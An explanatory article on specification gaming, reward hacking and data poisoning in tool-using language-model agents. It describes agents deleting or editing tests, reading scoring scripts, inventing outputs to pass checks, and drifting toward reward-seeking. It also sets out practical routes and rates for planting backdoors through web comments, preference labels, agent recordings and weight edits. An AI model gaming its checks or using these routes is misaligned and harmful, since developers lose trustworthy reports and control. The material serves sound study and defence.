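# Specification gaming and data poisoning as threats to tool-using agents

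## What tool-using agents are and how their behaviour can go wrong

A tool-using agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the software around it carries out that action through a tool such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The software then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. People use these agents to write programs, maintain servers and handle email, often with nobody watching each step.

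Some agents do harm because a user asks them to, but an agent can also do harm when the user asks for something ordinary. It may satisfy the letter of its task in a way that defeats the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming and which needs no attacker. Or the model inside the agent may carry a behaviour that an attacker planted by tampering with its training data or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The attacker may have done this long before the user gave the agent its task.

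### The agent loop

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to make three failing tests pass. Each test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions in force and the developer's request. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something such as list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

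The agent might run the tests, read three error messages, open the file they point to, change a line and run the tests again. The loop stops when the model produces a message, such as a report that all tests pass, without another tool call. One request can take hundreds of tool calls.

That closing message is a poor guide to what the agent did. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The message "all tests pass" may be true whether the agent repaired the program or deleted the tests.

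Tools also change the consequences of a bad output. If a chatbot produces a command that would erase a folder, the user can ignore it. If an agent produces the same command as a tool call and the harness runs it, the folder is erased. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives five conditions that must all hold for a hidden behaviour to leak data, written as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R. The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the behaviour (T), the agent must have the authority to act (A), a route out of the system must be open (E), and somebody must be in a position to receive the data (R). Access, authority and the route out all depend on the harness and its surroundings, so testing the model in a chat window cannot establish whether an agent built on it is safe.

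### How training shapes a model, and who can reach it

Developers train a model in stages, and different people can get at the data for each.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much text, and much of it comes from the open web, where strangers can write. An attacker can insert text by buying a lapsed domain that a published dataset still lists, or by editing Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). That paper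 examines a broader route, placing text on other people's web pages.

Some pipelines add further steps at this point. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an openly released model, lists "mid-training" and an extension to longer texts before the later stages, which are collectively called post-training.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to follow instructions by training on pairs of prompts and good responses. Organisations often collect these pairs from crowd workers and open-source contributors, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and vetting them is difficult. Attackers might also poison the data through outside contractors, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this route less well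 than that of poisoning web data.

Preference training uses comparisons, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then adjust the language model to score well on it. In direct preference optimisation, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, they skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods depend on the labels, which a hostile annotator can flip. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this attack. The datasets can be small enough that a single contributor could supply a noticeable share of the data. For example, the experimental agent pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used 9,369 preference pairs.

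The last training stage is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks, a fixed rule checks each result (for example, whether a sum is correct or the tests pass), and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The people who write the tasks and checking rules have influence over this stage, and it can go wrong even if they aren't hostile. If a rule accepts a bad solution, the model gets a reward for it and learns to repeat it. NIST gives this as the standard meaning of reward hacking, in which training converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

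Tampering can also happen after a model's original training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further or edit the weights, then publish the altered model for others to build on.

### Several causes for one symptom

The specification is everything that conveys the goal to the agent: the instructions, the tests and the score. Much of it consists of proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what somebody wants. Passing tests, for example, are a proxy for working code. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated goal in a way that the goal's author did not intend and would not accept. Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the score or reward itself, whether in training or in a test. Whether behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on the author's intent, not the model's state of mind. NIST takes the same approach to cheating in evaluations,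 where a solution can count as cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule.

Data poisoning means putting material into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The change may show all the time, as a bias would, or it may be a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or some other circumstance. What the agent does when triggered is called the payload. Someone who controls the model's weights can also install a backdoor without touching the training data. In prompt injection, the attacker works without changing the model's weights, by putting hostile instructions into something the agent will read while it works, such as a web page or an email. This can succeed because, as NIST explains, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels.

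If the developer returns to find that one of the three failing tests is gone, there are several possible explanations. The agent may have deleted it because that was the easiest way to get a clean result, which is specification gaming. The model may have learned from poisoned examples to remove security tests whenever a certain library appears. The agent may have followed a line in a project help file that said "delete obsolete tests first". Or it may have followed a similar note that it saved last week after reading a document an attacker wrote to plant that instruction. A strange command can be just as ambiguous. An agent that downloads a file from an unknown address may be fetching a ready-made answer to its task or delivering a payload. Matsuoka observes that implants, injections and ordinary malware can all leave "the same tool trace", although each calls for different forensic evidence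 and a different repair.

| Cause | Where it sits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The gap between the stated goal and the intended one, and any habit of exploiting such gaps that training has left | A better specification; further training |
| Poisoned data or altered weights | The model's weights | Replacing the model with a known good copy |
| Poisoned memory or document store | Files that the harness loads or searches | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
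| Prompt injection | The material in front of the agent during one task | Clearing the context and isolating the source |

An investigator can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the deletion stops when the same model works with an empty memory and a clean copy of the project, the investigator can suspect the memory or an injection. If it stops once a missing test counts as a failure, gaming is the more likely explanation. Neither check is conclusive, because almost anything can trigger a backdoor. Matsuoka's examples of possible triggers include the name of a connected tool and the state that builds up over several turns. If a clean-up happens to remove the trigger, a backdoored model will appear not to have a backdoor.

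The line between poisoned weights and poisoned memory needs particular care, since the literature uses "poisoning" for both. Matsuoka treats a backdoor as a rule about the whole system. The agent's action a depends on the weights θ, the current input x, the environment e (including retrieved documents), the stored memory m and the harness h. A trigger condition T(x, e, m, h) equals 1 or 0:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = malicious policy if T = 1, benign policy if T = 0.

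A backdoor in the weights stores this rule in θ. A planted memory or document can produce the same rule through m or e while θ stays as the developer released it. The two may look identical from outside, including the long quiet period before activation. The fix depends on where the rule is stored, because replacing the model leaves a planted memory in place and wiping the memory leaves the weights unchanged. NIST classes an attack on an agent's searchable documents as prompt injection because the attacker controls what the model reads at run time but not its training. That convention is more useful, and it limits "data poisoning" to attacks on training data.

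### Why a security agency lists gaming beside attacks

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. (The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; the US government now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).) NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, but not ordinary chatbots or people who use agents as weapons.

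CAISI divided the risks that come from the model into three groups. The first is attacks through data, either in training, as with data poisoning, or while the agent works, as with prompt injection. The second is models with intentionally placed backdoors. The third is uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, and specification gaming is the agency's first example. A backdoor that an outsider plants through web text seems to belong to both of the first two groups. The agency's announcement a few days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, instead put poisoned models in the second group, under "insecure models". This version is easier to apply for a company that buys a finished model, because the buyer can ask whether the problem lies in the input, in the model or in neither without knowing who tampered with what.

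Specification gaming can be treated as a security threat even though it involves no attacker, because NIST frames harm as a threat to confidentiality, availability or integrity. A system can lose any of these properties, whatever the cause. An agent that deletes a valid test damages the project's integrity just as an intruder would by deleting it. Gaming can also make a system easier to attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Some remedies apply to both gaming and attacks. For example, an agent without permission to delete files will not delete them, whether it is exploiting a loophole or being manipulated by an attacker.

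Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, also reported that agents in the agency's own evaluations had switched off the checks inside coding tests to pass them. They expected more capable models to find new ways of cheating. Each model is better at finding loopholes, even though the loopholes themselves do not change. This weakens the most natural objection to grouping specification gaming with data poisoning, which is that security is about opponents who adapt.

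The grouping still has a drawback, because who is responsible and what counts as an incident depend on the cause. Later joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), separates the causes again by treating actions that result from an injection or a planted backdoor as "instructed".

### Grades of evidence

Claims about gaming and poisoning are based on very different kinds of observation. Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels, which can also be applied to gaming with slight changes.

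- A controlled demonstration: researchers build the conditions, for instance by poisoning a model themselves or by writing a task with a loophole, and measure what follows.
- An observation of a released system: a model or product that the researchers have not altered shows the behaviour, though nobody has established malice or how common it is.
- A confirmed incident: the behaviour has real effects outside the laboratory, or somebody verifies that an artefact in circulation is malicious. For gaming, no malicious party need exist.
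- Conjecture: someone asserts a capability or a motive without an observation that others could reproduce or check.

Each grade applies to one link in a chain of events, and the grades for separate links cannot be combined into a grade for the whole chain. Suppose one team shows that strangers can get text into a training collection, a second that such text can install a backdoor, and a third that a backdoored agent will send out passwords. Controlled experiments have then demonstrated each link, but the whole sequence is still a conjecture about the world until someone observes a case that runs from start to finish. The success rates also do not carry over from one experiment to the next, since each team chose its own model, harness and task.

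Researchers also measure gaming and backdoors differently. Studies of gaming usually report an exploit rate, the share of runs in which the agent games the task. Studies of backdoors report an attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger present in which the payload appears. An attack success rate of 90% therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would encounter the trigger in ordinary use. Similarly, an exploit rate doesn't measure how often an agent would game tasks in ordinary use, because it depends on how many of the tested tasks contained a loophole and how easy the loopholes were to find.

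Specification gaming is also easier to observe than a backdoor planted through data poisoning. Anyone with access to a released agent can give it a task with a loophole and read the record of what it did. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and the person who planted it may be the only one who knows the trigger. So a lack of observed backdoors in released models is much less reassuring than a lack of observed gaming would be.

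## Why optimising a stated goal finds the gaps in it

The tests that a coding agent must pass are a proxy for the true objective, a working program. Among ordinary attempts, better programs usually pass more tests. But attempts that the test writer did not anticipate can pass the tests without producing a working program, and optimisation keeps them because it keeps whatever scores well.

Specification gaming is older than language models. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected early cases in 2020, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells three of them. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, fooling a human observer into thinking it had grabbed it. A simulated body exploited a bug to slide along the ground instead of walking as its designers wanted. Rogero notes that these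 simple systems found their tricks more or less by accident, and that training reinforced the tricks because they scored well.

### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true objective and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

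J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π does the real job worse than π′ but scores higher on the proxy. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the score never makes the true result worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. This proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot must either clean a room or skip it. None of the eight possible plans then scores higher than another while being worth less.

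That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and does nothing else. Its expected score and true value are both 0.5. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but has a true value of 1, so the coin-tossing robot gets a higher score despite having a lower true value. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a reversal always exists over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are the trivial cases where one of the reward functions gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically.

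The reason is that J(π) is a weighted sum. For every situation s and action a, it multiplies the reward R(s, a) by the expected number of times the policy takes action a in situation s (again with later times counting for less), then adds up the results. Adjusting a policy's probabilities can shift these counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two reward functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because both sets leave room for small shifts.

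The theorem does not extend to every limited set of policies. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues proved that some non-trivial, unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' action counts must not all lie on a single line. But the developer's own proxy can still be unsafe. The attic-only reward fails with just eight plans. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that scores best on a learned reward. There, the proxy is safe if switching from the reference policy to the top scorer loses no true reward, and even a crude proxy might meet this condition.

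An agent trained on a hackable proxy will not necessarily game its task. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either one. The definition also counts policies that do enormous good but score low, although Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and argues that a useful one also needs a standard for a reasonable proxy and a threshold for how bad the outcome must be.

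The theorem still means that a proxy's past success offers no reassurance, because the proxy may fail under further optimisation. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

### How training finds an exploit

Whether training produces a bad policy depends on what the model already tries and how often each kind of attempt is rewarded. Suppose a model attempts coding tasks and training reinforces the attempts that pass the tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. An exploit, such as code that makes the test program exit early and report success, always passes. At the start, 1% of attempts are exploits.

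In the simplest version of reinforcement, the mix of attempts in the next round matches the mix among this round's passes. If p is the share of exploits, then

next p = p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p)).

Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit, p / (1 − p), by the ratio of the two pass rates, 1 / 0.2 = 5. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 5 to 99, 25 to 99, and then 125 to 99, so after three rounds exploits make up more than half of all attempts.

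| Rounds of training | Exploits | Attempts that pass | Attempts that give a working program | Exploits if a hidden test catches most of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% | 0.13% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it triple, even though the share of attempts that produce a working program falls by more than half.

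In the last column, the developer adds a hidden test from the start, and the exploit passes only 10% of the time. The multiplier becomes 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the odds of an exploit halve each round. The odds fall as long as exploits pass less often than honest work, so the hidden test doesn't have to catch every exploit.

The same hidden test can therefore fail on harder tasks. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, an exploit that passes 10% of the time is still twice as likely to pass, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts doubles each round. In the original example, if the developer adds the hidden test after three rounds, exploits take another seven rounds to fall back to 1%.

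Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind and examines how they depend on the model's starting tendencies. In the example here, even if only one attempt in 10,000 is an exploit at the start, exploits make up more than half of all attempts after six rounds. The exploit doesn't spread if it never turns up, because a share of zero stays at zero.

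Actual training is more complicated than this. The agent also gets better at solving tasks honestly, and if its honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the exploit would have almost no advantage left. The reward may also have several parts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The reward model's score discourages exploits only if it is low for them.

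*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training loop that keeps the instances of a model whose actions earn rewards and drops the rest. If an automated scorer checks only whether the task is complete, any action that completes it earns the reward. This doesn't depend on the model's motives or on whether it has learned that the score is a proxy.

### What tools add

A model that can only write an answer has to game a test through the text of that answer, but an agent with tools can also act on everything around the test, which gives it many more possible policies. The developer in the previous section asked for three failing tests to pass. The agent can read the test files and write code that returns exactly the expected values, or it can edit the tests or the script that runs them. If a later step checks only that a results file exists, the agent can create the file without running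 anything. It can also search the web for somebody else's fix, as Rogero reports agents doing in coding benchmarks. The developer might welcome that last shortcut in everyday work, but it defeats the purpose of a test of the agent's own ability.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a task in which an agent can do two of these things. The agent has a command line and a set of small jobs, each described in its own file. One job is to summarise an article, but its file is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will verify that every job has an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file and then read the scoring script, which tested only the format. It then submitted an invented summary of the missing article.

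In the selection example, training could reinforce the exploit only because it turned up by chance in 1% of attempts. But an agent that can read the scoring script may work out an exploit on its first attempt.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the set of possible policies or the optimisation itself to prevent reward hacking. Removing a tool or a permission is one way to limit the policies. But an agent that cannot edit the test files can still write code that recognises the test inputs, so removing one exploit does not make the proxy unhackable.

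### Exploiting a measure and tampering with it

Code that returns memorised answers for the tested inputs exploits the fact that the tests cover too few inputs, without changing the tests. Deleting a test changes the measure of success itself. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score.

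The distinction matters for choosing a repair. A wider range of tests makes memorised answers less useful but does little against an agent that can rewrite the tests. In that case, the developer needs to put the grader out of the agent's reach.

The boundary between tampering and reward hacking is blurry. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects are visible in the environment. For example, a rule that counts a missing test as a failure penalises deleting tests. Test files are also part of the project, and sometimes the right response to an outdated test is to change it.

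Tampering doesn't require a plan. A commenter on the blog post *Physics of RL*, which models how reinforcement learning selects for certain kinds of reasoning, distinguishes whether an AI system plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something in the world that it can change. A system with no foresight might interfere with its own score once at random. The higher score would reinforce the behaviour, which would spread just as the exploit does in the selection example.

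### Why gaming continues when nobody pays a reward

An agent in ordinary use usually gets no reward for passing a test, and its weights stay fixed while it works. It may still game the task out of habit. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the example of an AI that has learned to grab trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. That rule doesn't mention reward, so the AI would keep grabbing trash after the rewards stopped. A coding agent could similarly learn to add a special case whenever a test keeps failing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic partly explains Claude Sonnet 3.7's special-casing of coding problems this way, and that the model's training had rewarded the behaviour.

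The model may instead have learned the more general goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. It would look for what a grader might accept even in a task without one. The evidence so far is mixed. Rogero summarises a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

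Sometimes the instruction is ambiguous. "Make the three failing tests pass" doesn't specify what the agent should do if one of the tests is wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built coding tasks in which one test expects an incorrect output. They count a solution as gaming if it passes every test, including the incorrect one. A reasonable contractor might disagree and take the tests as the definition of the job.

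These explanations lead to different predictions. Clearer instructions should remove gaming that comes from ambiguity but may do little about gaming that comes from habit. New information about what the grader rewards should change the behaviour of a model that seeks reward, but should have little effect on a model acting out of habit.

Some selection also continues after release. *Alignment by Socialization* gives the example of a customer who offers the next job to the instance that completed the last one. If the customer judges completion by a report that all tests pass, this choice favours gaming even though nobody is training the model.

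### Whether the agent was only following instructions

In the tasks with an incorrect test, it is fair to say that an agent that games the task followed its instructions, and that the person who wrote them should have written better ones. But if ambiguous instructions were the whole explanation for gaming, telling the agent not to cheat should end it.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether adding instructions to a prompt would reduce reward hacking, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. It fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also with a longer message that asked for no shortcuts because researchers would use the code to combat Alzheimer's disease.

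Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with prohibitions, though they used different models and tasks. Telling a model not to exploit a specific feature of its environment substantially reduced gaming, as did letting it give up on a task it could not complete, but neither eliminated it. Part of the difference may be that a specific prohibition states what is forbidden, while "do not cheat" leaves that open to interpretation. If so, the defence is partly right, because ambiguity explains some of the gaming.

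No list of prohibitions is complete. If a developer forbids an agent to delete tests, the agent can still skip them. Skalse and colleagues make a related point about reward functions. A reward for a narrow task is a proxy for people's broader values, and their theorem implies that this proxy is hackable, so a developer who rewards only the task may still encourage the agent to violate those values.

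The behaviour counts as specification gaming even if the defence succeeds, but the defence affects who should fix the problem. The author of an unclear instruction can rewrite it, but if the agent ignored a clear one, the model's developer has to change the training.

### Varied training and general strategies

Training on many different tasks may not be enough to prevent gaming, even if no single exploit is rewarded often enough to spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

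Training on more tasks could favour general ways of gaming the grader over tricks that work on only one task. If a developer spreads 1,000 training attempts evenly over 10 tasks, the model gets 100 attempts at each task in which to learn a trick specific to it. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only one. In both cases, the model can use all 1,000 attempts to learn a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and supplying exactly that.

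*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a simpler model, where the outcome depends on how much reasoning about reward improves the score, how quickly each approach improves with practice, and how well practice in one environment carries over to others. In simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as task-specific skills. With enough environments, it came to dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

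The post describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. For instance, it sorts every attempt into two kinds, with or without reasoning about reward. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about reward.

Skills unrelated to seeking reward can also carry over between environments. One commenter on the post gives the example of arithmetic, which probably generalises well. Varied training could therefore strengthen such skills as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking also need not lead to gaming, because a reward-seeker does good work wherever the grader accepts nothing else. The greater danger is a varied set of tasks whose graders share a weakness, such as a scoring script that the agent can read or edit. An exploit that works on all of those tasks is a general strategy, and adding more such tasks would give the model more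 practice at it.

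## How poisoned data or altered weights plant a hidden behaviour

When training spreads an exploit, it is because the tests reward it, and usually nobody intended that result. An attacker can deliberately use the same process by supplying training examples that pair a trigger with a harmful output labelled as correct.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a hidden behaviour planted in a small language model that answers factual questions. Its training examples teach it to give the correct answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the examples, the attacker puts a short, odd phrase before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. If a user then suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model replies that it is Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees with the user. Without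 the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before the poisoning.

### A policy with two branches

Matsuoka's rule for a backdoored agent becomes shorter if s stands for everything that affects the next action apart from the weights, with T(s) = 1 when the trigger is present:

p(a | s) = p_mal(a | s) if T(s) = 1, and p_benign(a | s) if T(s) = 0.

An agent with a hidden behaviour follows a malicious policy when the trigger is present and a benign policy otherwise. If the trigger is present in a fraction q of situations, someone who records the agent's actions without knowing the trigger sees the malicious policy in only that fraction of them. When q is one in a million, the recorded actions look like those of the benign policy.

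According to Matsuoka, the attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when the trigger is present, the agent to be otherwise as useful as a normal one, and accidental activations to be rare. In *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measure reliability by the attack success rate and accidental activations by the false-trigger rate, the probability that the payload appears when the trigger is absent. Accidental activations risk exposing the attacker. If an agent handles a million requests a day and the payload appears by mistake in one in 10,000, users have 100 chances a day to notice it.

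The trigger can be anything the model can recognise. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes triggers in the user's request, in tool output and in the agent's own written thoughts, as well as agents that behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to get it in front of the agent, for instance on a web page. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also tests a file path containing a particular company's name as a trigger. That company's own machines would supply the path, so the attacker would not have to. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), several triggers must appear in a set order, and each one leads to the next malicious step. If one is missing, the agent returns to ordinary behaviour.

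### How a model learns the condition

Poisoned examples all contain the trigger and the payload, but they usually share other features too. If they are all coding tasks, the model might associate the payload with coding instead of with the trigger. Syros and colleagues address this by pairing a poisoned recording of an agent's work with a clean copy that lacks only the trigger and the payload.

Adding clean examples to poisoned data can plant a hidden behaviour that the poisoned data alone does not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a certain name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A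 copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned the name and never when it did not. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

Transfer through number lists depends on both models starting from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary data, when training on obsolete bird names led a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century.

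They explain the pattern with a simple regression, in which the strength of the planted trait is

w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger.

The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data determine only their combined effect. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, then favours attributing the trait to the task. When somebody asks for a story, the trait does not appear even if the trigger is present, because the task is absent. Clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger or the trait, push w₁ towards zero, so w₂ has to account for the trait.

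The danger depends on the combination of poisoned and clean data, so a developer who examines training examples one at a time could miss it. Testing the poisoned examples alone could also mislead the developer. However, clean data is not always necessary. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists, a different model learned to answer in German without any clean data.

### Who can plant a backdoor, and what they control

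| Entry point | Who could reach it | What they would have to control | What they could not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who can publish or comment online | Text on pages that crawlers collect and filters keep | The model, its later training and its harness |
| Fine-tuning examples | Crowd workers, contributors to open datasets, customers of a fine-tuning service | Some of the prompts and responses | The rest of the pipeline |
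| Preference data | Annotators | Some of the prompts and labels | What the model writes during reinforcement learning |
| Recorded agent runs | People who supply recordings | Actions and tool results within some runs | How the developer mixes and uses the recordings |
| Published weights and adapters | Anyone who can upload a model | The whole of their own training process | Who downloads the model and which harness they use |
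| Direct edits to weights | Anyone who can alter a copy that others will use | The weights themselves | What users do with the model afterwards |

An attacker who writes web text might reach many models but has very little control over any of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that text planted in a public comment section ends up in training data. Comments appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations on stored copies, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% for an attempt on a random page.

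At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which has been enough in some experiments. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The estimate treats every comment section as open to the attacker, but moderators would make the task harder.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows that an attacker can predict when a regular snapshot of Wikipedia will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before then only has to last until the article is copied, so it can enter the training data even if moderators later revert it.

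An attacker who poisons preference data has to influence both the reward model and the language model trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and labels the more harmful response as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the word was present. To get the behaviour into the final language model, the annotator had to poison about 5%. The annotator can influence the responses the language model generates during reinforcement learning only through the reward model.

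Developers use recorded agent runs to teach a model how to act over many steps, which gives an attacker more places to insert a malicious action. Each recording contains an instruction followed by the agent's thoughts, actions and observations. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that the malicious action can go at any intermediate step and follow any thought. Syros and colleagues distinguish payloads that end the task, such as wiping the project, from payloads that run alongside it. With the second kind, the agent still finishes the job and can report only the result the user asked for.

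An attacker who publishes a model can choose the data, the training method, the trigger and the payload, but has to persuade people to use it. Good performance helps, and Syros and colleagues found that their backdoored models could beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks. An attacker can also publish an adapter, a small file of additional weights that users attach to an existing model.

The trigger can be something the user does to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reviews attacks in which the published model behaves normally until the user compresses it to run on a smaller machine or fine-tunes it on harmless data. Researchers have tested the fine-tuning attack only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

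An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, which takes almost no training examples. One method that the survey describes inserts the backdoor as if it were a fact, so that the trigger retrieves the payload much as "capital of Peru" retrieves "Lima". It needs about 15 samples and access to the weights. In the survey's own tests, though, weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models were much less effective on newer ones.

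### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a developer tests the agent on 10,000 prompts. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

In ten million calls after release, the agent will meet the trigger about ten times. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general form. If a trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts, m prompts include it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, and it first appears after 1/ε prompts on average. A tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε prompts to meet it with probability at least 1 − η.

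| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Expected appearances in ten million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 3 billion | 0.01 |

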